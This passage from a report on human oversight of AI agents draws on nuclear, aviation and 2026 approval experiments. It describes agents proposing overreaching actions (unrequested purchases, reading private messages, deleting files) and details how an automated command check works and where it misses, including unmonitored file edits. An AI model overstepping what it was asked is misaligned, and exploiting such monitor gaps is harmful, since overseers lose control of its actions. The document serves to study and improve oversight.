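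People's ratings of their own performance were a better guide, with a significant correlation in seven of the ten comparisons. The effort rating complicates using the total NASA-TLX score as a pass mark. In all three comparisons with long watches, people who reported more effort detected signals better. Reporting more effort also raises the total score, so a diligent overseer can appear more overloaded than a careless one.

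There are several reasons why workload and performance may not match. Someone facing a harder task may try harder, so that workload rises while performance stays the same. Failing a task may also lead someone to rate it as harder. And effort can't make up for missing information. If the agent's log leaves out the command that deleted a file, for example, reading the log more carefully won't reveal it.

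Matthews and colleagues suggest that researchers can either work out what each workload measure represents or use whichever ones predict the outcome they care about. A developer testing an oversight role can keep a measure only if it helps predict missed errors in that role. Comparing each person's results under light and heavy loads is also better than comparing different people, because people use rating scales differently and differ physiologically. Matthews and colleagues think the measures may agree better within one person than between people.

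### Workload and fatigue in work with AI

In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people answered alone, then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestions were right 80 per cent of the time. When the EEG indicated a high workload, people's odds of resisting a wrong suggestion were about a tenth of those at low workload. People with AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone on low-workload images, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload images. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI made no significant difference.

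This links workload to missed AI errors but doesn't show that workload caused them. The high-workload images were also harder to recognise, so people had less information they could use to contradict the AI. An overseer with too many easy requests might make different mistakes.

Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded 60 students in Italy and Denmark as they wrote one program with ChatGPT and one without. With AI, the ratio of theta to alpha brain waves was lower only during the first task, and blinking was more frequent only during the second. The researchers interpret both differences as lower mental engagement. Heart-rate variability and skin conductance, measured in 34 of the students, did not differ significantly. Whether a student used AI explained less than a tenth of the variation in any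 signal, and most of the rest came from differences between students.

In *Beyond Productivity*, a field study by Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026), 21 professional developers at the software company SAP rated the mental load of each task from 1 to 7 over four days. They rated tasks with AI about one point higher than tasks without it, after adjustment for task type and length. Yet the same developers tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort in general. They chose when to use AI, so they may have used it for the harder tasks. A company that only asks its staff whether AI makes work easier could miss the tasks that it makes harder.

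The wristband data added very little. The type of task, its length and the use of AI together explained 32 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Variation in skin temperature, the most informative bodily signal, explained another 1.4 per cent, and the heart measures gave no detectable improvement. Heart data were usable for only 263 of the 382 tasks, partly because people move their hands when they work.

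More mental work can also mean better checking. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues in which developers who knew that code came from an AI system checked it better but had a higher workload. Choosing the arrangement with the lowest workload would have led to worse checking.

Surveys can detect fatigue that builds up over weeks, which a one-hour experiment can't. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. The researchers defined "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive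 impact of AI* gives the share as 26 per cent in marketing, 18 per cent in software development and about 9 per cent in management.

The survey linked this fatigue to more errors and a greater intention to quit, but it can't establish the cause. People who oversee many agents may have had more demanding jobs to begin with. The 14 per cent figure also includes everyone who had ever felt this way, not just those who are exhausted on a given day. Employers may be adding to the load. Some companies reward staff for how much AI they use, according to the article on the survey excerpted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026).

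### Choosing a measure for each stage of a test

The unweighted NASA-TLX is easy to use for comparing early designs, and its subscales suggest what to change. Boring, Joe and colleagues (2015) found no standard measures for assessing, early in design, whether operators work satisfactorily with a new nuclear control system. In *Operator Performance Metrics for Control Room Modernization*, they favour simple measures that a plant can readily collect, including NASA-TLX. *Synthetic TLX* proposes using simulation to forecast the scores before anyone has done the task. Such forecasts might help a developer choose which designs to try, but even scores from real people predict performance poorly.

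A trial over a full shift needs a measure that tracks workload over time. The tester could ask for a one-question rating every 20 minutes, time the replies to a colleague's messages, and plant errors in both busy and quiet periods. If the clerk misses more errors when her ratings are high, she probably needs fewer requests. If she misses more when they are low, she may need other work or shorter periods of monitoring. Bodily measures suit laboratory studies in which a question would interrupt the task, if the researchers can control light and movement. After release, a company can use occasional ratings and fatigue surveys to notice that the job has changed, for example because each person now oversees twice as many agents.

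None of these measures can replace the catch rate, because missing an error takes no effort. If the clerk suspects the changed account number and checks the supplier's file, her workload goes up. But if she takes it for a routine update or never sees it, she has no extra effort to report and still has time to answer her colleague promptly, so every measure could show a low workload for the afternoon on which she lost €40,000.

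## Full rehearsals in nuclear plants and aviation

A full rehearsal tests the whole oversight role at once. The people who will do the job respond to a simulated emergency with their usual colleagues, equipment and procedures, and testers record whether they succeed in time. Nuclear regulators ask for rehearsals before a plant may rely on its staff to prevent an accident. Aviation regulators want similar evidence before an aircraft may fly with a given number of pilots.

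### People in place of fire barriers

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to separate such cables with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, a one-hour barrier plus fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers, or six metres of clear space plus the same detectors and suppression. In the early 1990s the NRC found that a common barrier material did not withstand fire for as long as it should. Some plants never replaced it and planned instead that, in a fire, a worker would turn a valve or open a circuit breaker by hand, often without the NRC's approval.

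A company makes a similar substitution when it lets an AI agent delete files and relies on a person to refuse the wrong deletions instead of blocking them in software. The NRC accepted that a person could sometimes replace a barrier if the plant could prove it. It began writing the criteria into its regulations, but abandoned that effort and published them as guidance for its own reviewers in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, by Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2007).

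Under the guide, actions should be reliable as well as feasible, with a high success rate across different crews. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

The plant's analysis has four elements:

1. The time available, which engineers calculate from how the fire could spread and how the reactor would respond.
2. The time that people need to diagnose the problem and act, including fetching tools, walking to the valve and confirming that the action worked.
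3. A comparison of the two times, with an explanation of why the time available is enough.
4. An allowance for whatever could make a real emergency slower than the rehearsal.

The first three establish feasibility, and the fourth is needed for reliability. Engineers can calculate the available time pessimistically, for example by assuming that the fire immediately destroys everything in a room and that the detectors respond late. If the crew needs more time than that, the plant may argue that the assumptions were too harsh, but it has to justify this.

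The guide also bars a worker who has to turn a valve during a fire from serving on the fire brigade for that fire. The accounts clerk would need a similar rule if suppliers phone about late payments on the same afternoon that the agent queues the largest batch.

### The demonstration

The estimate of the time people need must come from a demonstration by at least one established crew, which the plant picks at random. The crew works with the minimum staff the plant allows on a shift. In the control room, operators respond to simulated alarms, find the right procedure, and summon and direct the workers, while handling whatever else the fire would require. Testers start timing at the first indication of fire, so the result includes the time operators take to notice and understand the problem, which a drill starting at the valve would leave out.

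The NRC guide warns against "preconditioning", which means making conditions easier for the test than they would be in an emergency. The plant shouldn't choose only from the crews that trained most recently, lay out the tools in advance, or loosen a valve wheel that is usually stiff. Workers should start from as far away as is reasonable, and the measured time should include finishing or securing whatever they were doing.

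If the crew takes too long, the plant can't rely on the action as it stands. It can shorten the route, store equipment beside the valve or add staff, and then repeat the demonstration, or it can go back to a physical barrier. Crews must repeat demonstrations of complicated actions at intervals because access routes and equipment change. If a crew fails a later demonstration, the plant has to look for a remedy again.

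The engineer who had to repair a half-finished database move would have failed such a demonstration, since she needed 37 minutes and had 30. If the company gave her a tool that lists the records the agent has moved, her search would take 5 minutes instead of 20, and the whole repair would take 22. The repair would then be feasible with eight minutes to spare, but the company would still have to decide whether that margin is enough for a colleague who has never used the tool, or for a night when the network is slow.

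### How much extra time to allow

The NRC found no suitable data on how much longer an action takes in a real fire, so in April and May 2004 it asked six specialists in areas such as plant operation, inspection, fire risk and human factors to estimate the difference.

In one example, two workers protect a cooling system in a demonstration that takes 24 minutes. The specialists estimated the time for each step, allowing for delays from things such as differences between people, poor radio contact or water on the floor. Their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes and averaged 34. They disagreed most about closing a single valve, which took 4 minutes in the demonstration. One specialist allowed 14 minutes and the others between 5 and 8. In a harder example, the demonstration took 32 minutes and their estimates ranged from 43 to 60.

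The panel settled on a factor of at least two, partly so that workers would have time to notice and correct their own mistakes. A crew that needs 15 minutes in the demonstration should have at least 30 in a real fire. The guide describes the panel's exercise to illustrate how to think about delays and does not require the factor of two.

The lognormal distribution that fits takeover times gives a rough check on the factor of two. If the demonstration takes the median time, doubling it covers at least 99 per cent of later attempts as long as σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms of a crew's completion times, is no more than 0.30. But one demonstration isn't enough to tell whether the crew was typical or fast. If the demonstration is a random draw from the same distribution and σ is 0.30, about 5 per cent of later attempts will take more than twice as long. With a σ of 0.47, the value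 for young drivers who were reading, the share is 15 per cent. A factor of two is therefore reasonable for practised crews following a written procedure, but probably too small for people whose times vary as much as those drivers' did.

With a factor of two, the engineer would need 44 minutes. The company could start the database move earlier, so that the engineer has 44 minutes before the website reopens even if the move fails at the last moment.

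### Testing a whole control room

A control-room crew does many things at once, and each can interfere with the others. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, in *Integrated System Validation* (1997), argue that showing that the components are reliable doesn't establish that the whole system works, because its performance depends on how they interact. In integrated system validation, crews work through simulated events using the finished design. Testers then judge whether the equipment, software, procedures and people together keep the plant safe.

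The test is useful only if its results predict what will happen in the real plant. O'Hara and colleagues divide this requirement into four kinds of validity, which apply just as well to the clerk who oversees the payment agent:

- System representation validity: the test includes the parts of the real job that affect performance, such as the interface, the staff and the range of events. A test in which the clerk's phone never rings lacks it.
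- Performance representation validity: the measures cover everything important and have sensible pass marks. Counting only the frauds she stops would ignore the honest suppliers whose payments she delays.
- Test design validity: the way testers run the test does not distort the result. An observer who leans forward whenever a planted fraud appears is giving the answer away.
- Statistical conclusion validity: the results are strong enough to support a conclusion about future performance. One good afternoon from one clerk is not.

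### Four operators and a new turbine control system

*Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes a test at a US nuclear plant that was replacing its analogue turbine controls with digital ones. Four operators worked through 11 scenarios over about two days in the plant's simulator. The testers split them into two teams and ran two of the scenarios with both teams to get some idea of how much people differ.

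Expert observers rated how well the operators did each task, how well they understood the state of the plant and how they worked together. The operators rated their own awareness, rated their workload on the NASA-TLX scale, and were interviewed after each scenario. To pass, they had to complete their turbine tasks correctly and without confusion, with workload and awareness "within acceptable bounds".

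An acceptable limit on workload is hard to set because NASA-TLX has no agreed cutoff. Braarud and colleagues considered measuring the same operators in the old control room and requiring the new one to be about as good. They decided against it because the new system automated some of the work. Comparing the effort of testing valves by hand with the effort of watching a computer test them would have shown little about whether either was acceptable.

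The testers sorted the problems they found by how serious the consequences could be. None fell into the most serious category, so the plant could go ahead, provided it dealt with those in the second. A developer may find such a list more useful than a single score, because it shows what to repair.

Braarud and colleagues call a team of four "not ideal" but sufficient for a limited upgrade to a non-safety system. All four had already trained on the new controls. The testers also skipped the uneventful parts of starting up a turbine to concentrate on the tasks the upgrade affected. This is an efficient way to find confusing screens, but it leaves out the long quiet periods when people's attention falls.

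### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, wanted to run up to 12 of them from one control room. This is the fan-out question from robotics, applied to reactors. The usual US rules would have required up to 12 licensed operators at the controls. NuScale first proposed a shift of six, according to an NRC paper: a shift manager, a supervisor, a technical adviser and three reactor operators. In August 2016 two crews each completed three demanding scenarios in a simulator, and NRC staff audited one of the two weeks of tests, NEI Magazine reports. A later validation of the whole control room used three crews and 12 scenarios, according to a presentation by NuScale (2020).

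NuScale then proposed to cut the shift from six people to three. It would also drop the technical adviser, a post the NRC created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to give every crew independent engineering advice. The NRC's evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published with its staffing plan, describes the test behind this proposal. Two crews, drawn from people who had taken part in the earlier validation, faced three new scenarios. In one, the crew could not prevent damage to a reactor core. In another, a single event affected every reactor, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

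The crews completed every task except one, an administrative job without a deadline that they put aside to deal with a fault. They scored between 90 and 100 per cent on awareness of the plant's condition. Average workload on NASA-TLX ranged from 10 for one reactor operator to 28 for the other. The highest single rating was 80, which a supervisor gave for frustration in the scenario where core damage was unavoidable.

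The NRC took the low average ratings as support for the smaller crew, but the tasks the crew completed successfully are better evidence. An average of 10 is lower than the ratings from people who did nothing but wait. In scenarios designed to be demanding, an average that low suggests either a very easy job or too little to do.

Every scenario also started with all three operators in the control room, although the staffing plan lets one of them be anywhere on the site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that two people could begin stabilising the plant while the third returned. The NRC agreed that the gap was not significant. The fire guide, by contrast, requires workers to start from as far away as is reasonable.

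The NRC could be lenient because the reactor requires so little operator action. Operators don't have to do anything in the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. In rarer accidents, only two human actions are important, and one person can do either from the control room. The NRC approved the crew of three in May 2021 on condition that this remains true, and a version of the reactor that requires more of its operators would need a new evaluation. The finding that three people can oversee 12 reactors therefore applies only to this design. A developer who wants one person to oversee 12 AI agents could likewise start by reducing the number of situations in which an agent's safety depends on that person.

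### Whether the nuclear guidance still applies

The NRC still publishes the fire guide and the 1997 report on validation, but both are guidance for reviewers and don't bind a plant by themselves. A plant that meets every criterion in the fire guide can still break the fire regulations, for example by lacking detectors. The NRC has since updated its broader guide on how its staff apply the criteria, most recently as *Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants* (2023).

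Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote the 1997 report for the NRC to supply criteria for its general human factors manual, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. The latest revision the NRC lists is the third, from 2012, and O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to it for the detailed review procedures.

The underlying regulations may change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its rules for licensing and overseeing existing and new reactors, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). In October it finalized the first major reactor rule under the same presidential order. The rule lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors but requires them to identify any differences from their own design that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).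 A company that reuses an oversight test from one AI product for another should likewise identify any differences between the products that could affect safety.

### How aviation sets the minimum crew

Every airliner has a minimum flight crew, which the regulator sets when it certifies the design. Under US rules, the crew must be sufficient for safe operation, considering the workload on each member, how easily each can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. The rules list six basic functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the aircraft's systems, and making command decisions.

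They also list ten factors that affect workload. These include the number and urgency of procedures, how much concentration the work takes and for how long, the degree of automation, and tasks that take a pilot away from the seat. Two other factors require the manufacturer to consider the extra work that an emergency creates and what happens if one pilot in a crew of two becomes incapacitated.

The manufacturer analyses these tasks and then has pilots fly the aircraft, or a simulator, on realistic routes with bad weather, heavy radio traffic and equipment failures. There is no set score above which workload is too high, so regulators rely heavily on comparison with aircraft that crews already fly safely. The turbine testers rejected this benchmark approach, but it works better in aviation, where a new airliner usually resembles an older one. For a new kind of AI agent, there may be no earlier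 oversight role to compare with.

Certification sets only a lower limit on crew size. A separate operating rule requires US airlines to have at least two pilots on board, however easy the aircraft is to fly.

### The reaction times behind the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

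Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that the pilots would correct such a fault by recognising the unwanted movement, pulling against it and adjusting the trim. If that was not enough, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the motor that moved the horizontal tail. In its final report of September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic.

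Boeing did test the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that the tests missed the problem because they did not simulate the broken sensor. Boeing only made the simulator's tail surface move as MCAS would move it. On the accident flights, the broken sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The airline crews therefore had to deal with several symptoms that pointed to different problems, instead of the one clear symptom in the simulator. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the manual that the Lion Air pilots used.

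Of the four steps, the test covered acting fairly well but made understanding much too easy. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. The Safety Board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to develop better ways to check such assumptions during certification.

Before lifting its ban on MAX flights in November 2020, the FAA required Boeing to change the software so that it compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never overpowers a pilot who pulls back. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The act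 calls for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. It also directs the FAA to have airline pilots with varying levels of experience take part in evaluations of new aircraft, so that manufacturers don't depend only on their own test pilots.

A developer can repeat Boeing's mistake with an AI agent by planting an error without the other problems a real failure would cause. A real failure in a company's supplier database might change one account number, produce forty harmless warnings and slow down the screen the clerk uses to check the file. If she sees only the changed number in the test, her response time is weak evidence of how quickly she would respond to the real failure.

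### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls this extended minimum crew operations and commissioned a study of its risks from a group of research organisations led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory. The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as today's two-pilot operations.

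When one pilot flies while the other rests, the pilot flying may fall asleep, become ill or need the toilet, and has no colleague awake to notice a mistake. The resting pilot is a weak backup, because people think slowly for some minutes after they wake. Counting both as available would overestimate the crew, just as a company would overestimate its oversight by counting an engineer asleep at home as a second overseer. The time required has to include waking that person, waiting until they can think clearly, and explaining the situation.

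Those who wanted to change the crew had to show that flying with one pilot in cruise was as safe as the arrangement it would replace. The study did not have to prove that it was dangerous. A company that plans to cut its reviewers from two to one could adopt the same rule and keep both until a test shows that one does as well as two.

### What rehearsals tend to miss

These rehearsals usually test very few crews. The fire guide accepts one, the turbine test had four people in total, and NuScale's test of the three-person shift had two crews. If one crew in four would fail, two randomly chosen crews would still both pass more than half the time. The fire guide partly makes up for this by adding extra time, which is a sensible way to allow for slower crews. Extra time doesn't help crews that misunderstand the problem, because they may spend it continuing with the wrong remedy.

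The participants are also better prepared than they will be later. NuScale's crews had 30 hours of simulator training after the earlier validation and practised with old scenarios before the test. Only 3 of the 20 events in the new scenarios had come up in training, so the crews can't have memorised the answers. But everyone in a simulator knows that something is about to go wrong. Rehearsals therefore test well whether a crew can understand, decide and act, but they are poor at showing whether it would have noticed a silent failure at the end of a dull night. Planting mammograms among radiologists' ordinary cases tested noticing much better.

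The choice of scenarios is probably the hardest weakness to correct, because the applicant knows the system best and also wants it to pass. NuScale selected its own test events, although by a method the NRC had reviewed. The turbine test was more independent, because its two leaders came from a Norwegian research institute and had played no part in the design. They drafted the scenarios and measures, discussed them with plant staff and made the final decisions. A developer could likewise let an outside tester read its incident records and choose the failures, without telling the product team which ones to expect.

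## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

Somebody who oversees an AI agent usually has to spot a rare error without warning, unlike a crew in a rehearsal. In 2026 several research teams tested how well people do this by giving them agents' work that contained dangerous commands, unrequested actions, faulty code or wrong answers, and recording what they let through.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

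Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people review these commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not that it concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The agent never ran this command, so approving it did no harm.

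Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a drop that resembles the vigilance decrement. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

Planting only one error per person kept errors rare and meant that no earlier error could put a tester on guard. But this design requires a great many people. A company with ten overseers would get only ten results.

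The post doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so their sensitivity (d') is unknown. If they rejected 3 per cent, which is about how often Claude Code's users reject prompts in everyday work, their d' was 0.78, meaning they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but poorly. If they rejected 13.6 per cent, their d' was 0, meaning they were rejecting commands at random.

The testers also weren't working on their own code. An engineer whose database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt, so people may do better on real projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check.

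### Unrequested actions in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people without a software background on more familiar decisions. In the main sample of 113, each person supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's goals required, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

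One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3 per cent), so they caught 59.7 per cent. They also refused 5.9 per cent of the required actions. Together, these two rates give a d' of 1.8.

Nearly a third of the wrong approvals were for one action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, they approved only 32 per cent of the overreaching actions. Some of them may have welcomed the call, in which case they disagreed with the researcher about how much help an assistant should give and did not make a mistake.

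Another group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They stopped 39.6 per cent of the overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action (95 per cent confidence interval: 8 to 32 points).

The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the prompts arrived, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions. These included 24 of 56 actions that they had said, before the simulated day began, the assistant should never take. "Never" would have been the best rule for private information, since no required action involved reading any, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They did not know in advance which actions would be required, so keeping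 the choice open was understandable.

Yan's experiment can't show why this group approved so much. They may have assumed that, because they had set rules, whatever still reached them was probably fine. The rules reduced the number of prompts per person from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably reduce the total time, including the time spent setting the rules. People in every group reported a high sense of control, so asking them whether they felt in charge would not have revealed which arrangement protected them least.

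The session took about 11 minutes, and participants didn't risk their own money or messages. Yan also added people to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar in the original sample.

### Why one group caught 14 per cent and another 60

The gap between the testers' 13.6 per cent and the 59.7 per cent in Yan's study is surprising, because the testers faced a clearly dangerous command, a more obvious error than the unrequested purchase of a lounge pass. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* helps narrow down the reasons. It reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The players made 409,000 decisions, though they chose to take part and the game wasn't an academic study.

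| People | Harmful or unrequested prompts | Share of these stopped | Acceptable actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers doing coding work | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| People supervising a simulated day | 7 of 18 | 59.7% | 5.9% |
| Players of the browser game | About 34% | 66.3% | 43–59% for three often-blocked commands |

Rarity is probably a large part of the explanation. In the visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, it lowered the catch rate by 0.95 on the z scale. If rarity affected permission prompts equally, it would reduce the 59.7 per cent in Yan's study to about 24 per cent, which is most of the way to 13.6 per cent.

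Session length can explain only a little, since the testers caught just 17 per cent even early on. Divided attention may matter more, as it did in the complacency experiments. The testers were writing code, and each prompt interrupted them, whereas the people in Yan's study only had to supervise. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

The people in Yan's study were also better prepared than the testers. Before the simulated day, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, so they could easily guess that permissions mattered. The game's players also got a warning about threats, but the testers had no such hint.

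The wording of Yan's prompts probably helped as well. They described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, while a coding agent's prompt shows a technical command. Technical wording alone can't explain the 14 per cent catch rate, because the game's players also saw technical commands and stopped two-thirds of the harmful ones. However, they were generally suspicious, and blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45 per cent of the time. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

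How often players missed a harmful command in the game also depended on its type. They missed 12 per cent of obviously destructive commands but 35 per cent of those that tried to read files they should not have accessed, such as stored passwords. They missed one command 65 per cent of the time. It looked like an ordinary request to run a script, and the only evidence that the script was harmful was in the log above the prompt. A developer who tests people only with planted commands that would wipe a disk will therefore overestimate how often they catch harmful commands in general.

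None of these studies varied one condition at a time, so we can only guess at the relative importance of rarity, other work and preparation. A developer could measure the effects of rarity and other work for a particular role by showing the same harmful command to people with and without other work. In each group, some people would see it once in 20 prompts and others once in 200.

### People and an automated check on the same commands

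Anthropic also ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The published counts give the following overlap.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check blocked 89 per cent of the commands. If each command had needed approval from both the check and the tester, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but 5.2 per cent of those it missed. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a human reviewer behind an automated one may add less than the person's overall catch rate suggests.

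Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an earlier version of auto mode. A language model read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter checked each command and erred towards blocking, and the model then reasoned at greater length about the commands the filter flagged.

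Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 commands from its employees' work and the miss rate on 52 real actions that had exceeded what an employee authorised. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary commands and missed 6.6 per cent of the unauthorised actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. This raises d' from 2.9 to 3.6, so the extra reasoning made the check better at distinguishing unauthorised actions from ordinary commands, and also less likely to block either.

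The 17 per cent miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had later flagged, so the set leaves out those that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

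*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but other details, such as how much the agent could change, were not. A major reason was that the agent made file edits the check did not monitor. Anthropic had chosen to leave edits inside a project unchecked because programmers can review and reverse them later.

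The experiment with the testers compared the check against people who approved prompts while doing something else. It did not test reviewers whose only job is to examine a few risky commands with plenty of time for each. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Who makes the final decision after a check flags an action also matters. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer route, and manual approval resumes only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Yan's study, by contrast, a group of 44 people made the final decision on every action that a model flagged. The model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred ten, including all seven overreaching ones. Blocking all ten would have stopped every overreaching action, but also three required ones. The people approved nearly all the required actions, but they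 also approved overreaching ones in 142 of 308 cases (46.1 per cent).

Seven in ten of the prompts that group saw were for overreach, yet the group was no stricter than the people who reviewed all 18 actions. So making errors more common among the cases people review may not be enough to make them more careful. A company that has a person review cases after an automated check should test the two together, because the person can reverse the check's correct decisions as well as its mistakes.

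### Faulty code that passed its tests

An overseer can refuse a command with one click, but has to check finished work to find out whether it is right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, so it failed the supplied tests and included a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it passed the tests but had a silent defect, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

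Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). They readily identified the visible failures, but the study has no comparable catch rate for these because nobody could hand in their code until the tests passed. The comparison therefore shows that people respond to an alarm they can't ignore, but it doesn't measure how much the alarm helps.

Participants' confidence barely predicted their performance. After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. These ratings were useful only when the researchers compared each one with that person's usual rating, since some people rate themselves as thorough whatever they do.

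Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. Most of the losses came near the start, when people checked the code, but too generally. They reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without naming anything to look for. Neither would expose the missing refunds, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Reminding people to be careful would probably have helped little, since nearly all were already checking. A list of situations the tests did not cover might have helped more.

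Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their catch rate then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They did extra checks no more often than before, but they aimed them better and interpreted the results of those checks better. Practice may account for some of the gain. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company should probably choose overseers who know the work well, even if they have seldom used an agent.

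Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The average over all 71 tasks was about 7.8 minutes, so a planner who used it would allow three minutes less than successful work took, although the time for successful work includes making the repair. Participants who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time without typing, presumably reading or thinking, so a company that measures diligence by clicks and keystrokes could rate people who miss defects as more diligent. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successes from failures, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

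The overall figure of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught the missing refunds 75 per cent of the time, but only 8 per cent caught a program that merged two gym classes when one began just as the other ended. Four of the six tasks also contained a defect, a far higher rate than a good agent would produce.

Some evidence suggests that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test. If that test confirms it, a tester should leave a stretch of correct work between planted errors.

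### Redesigning the record that reviewers read

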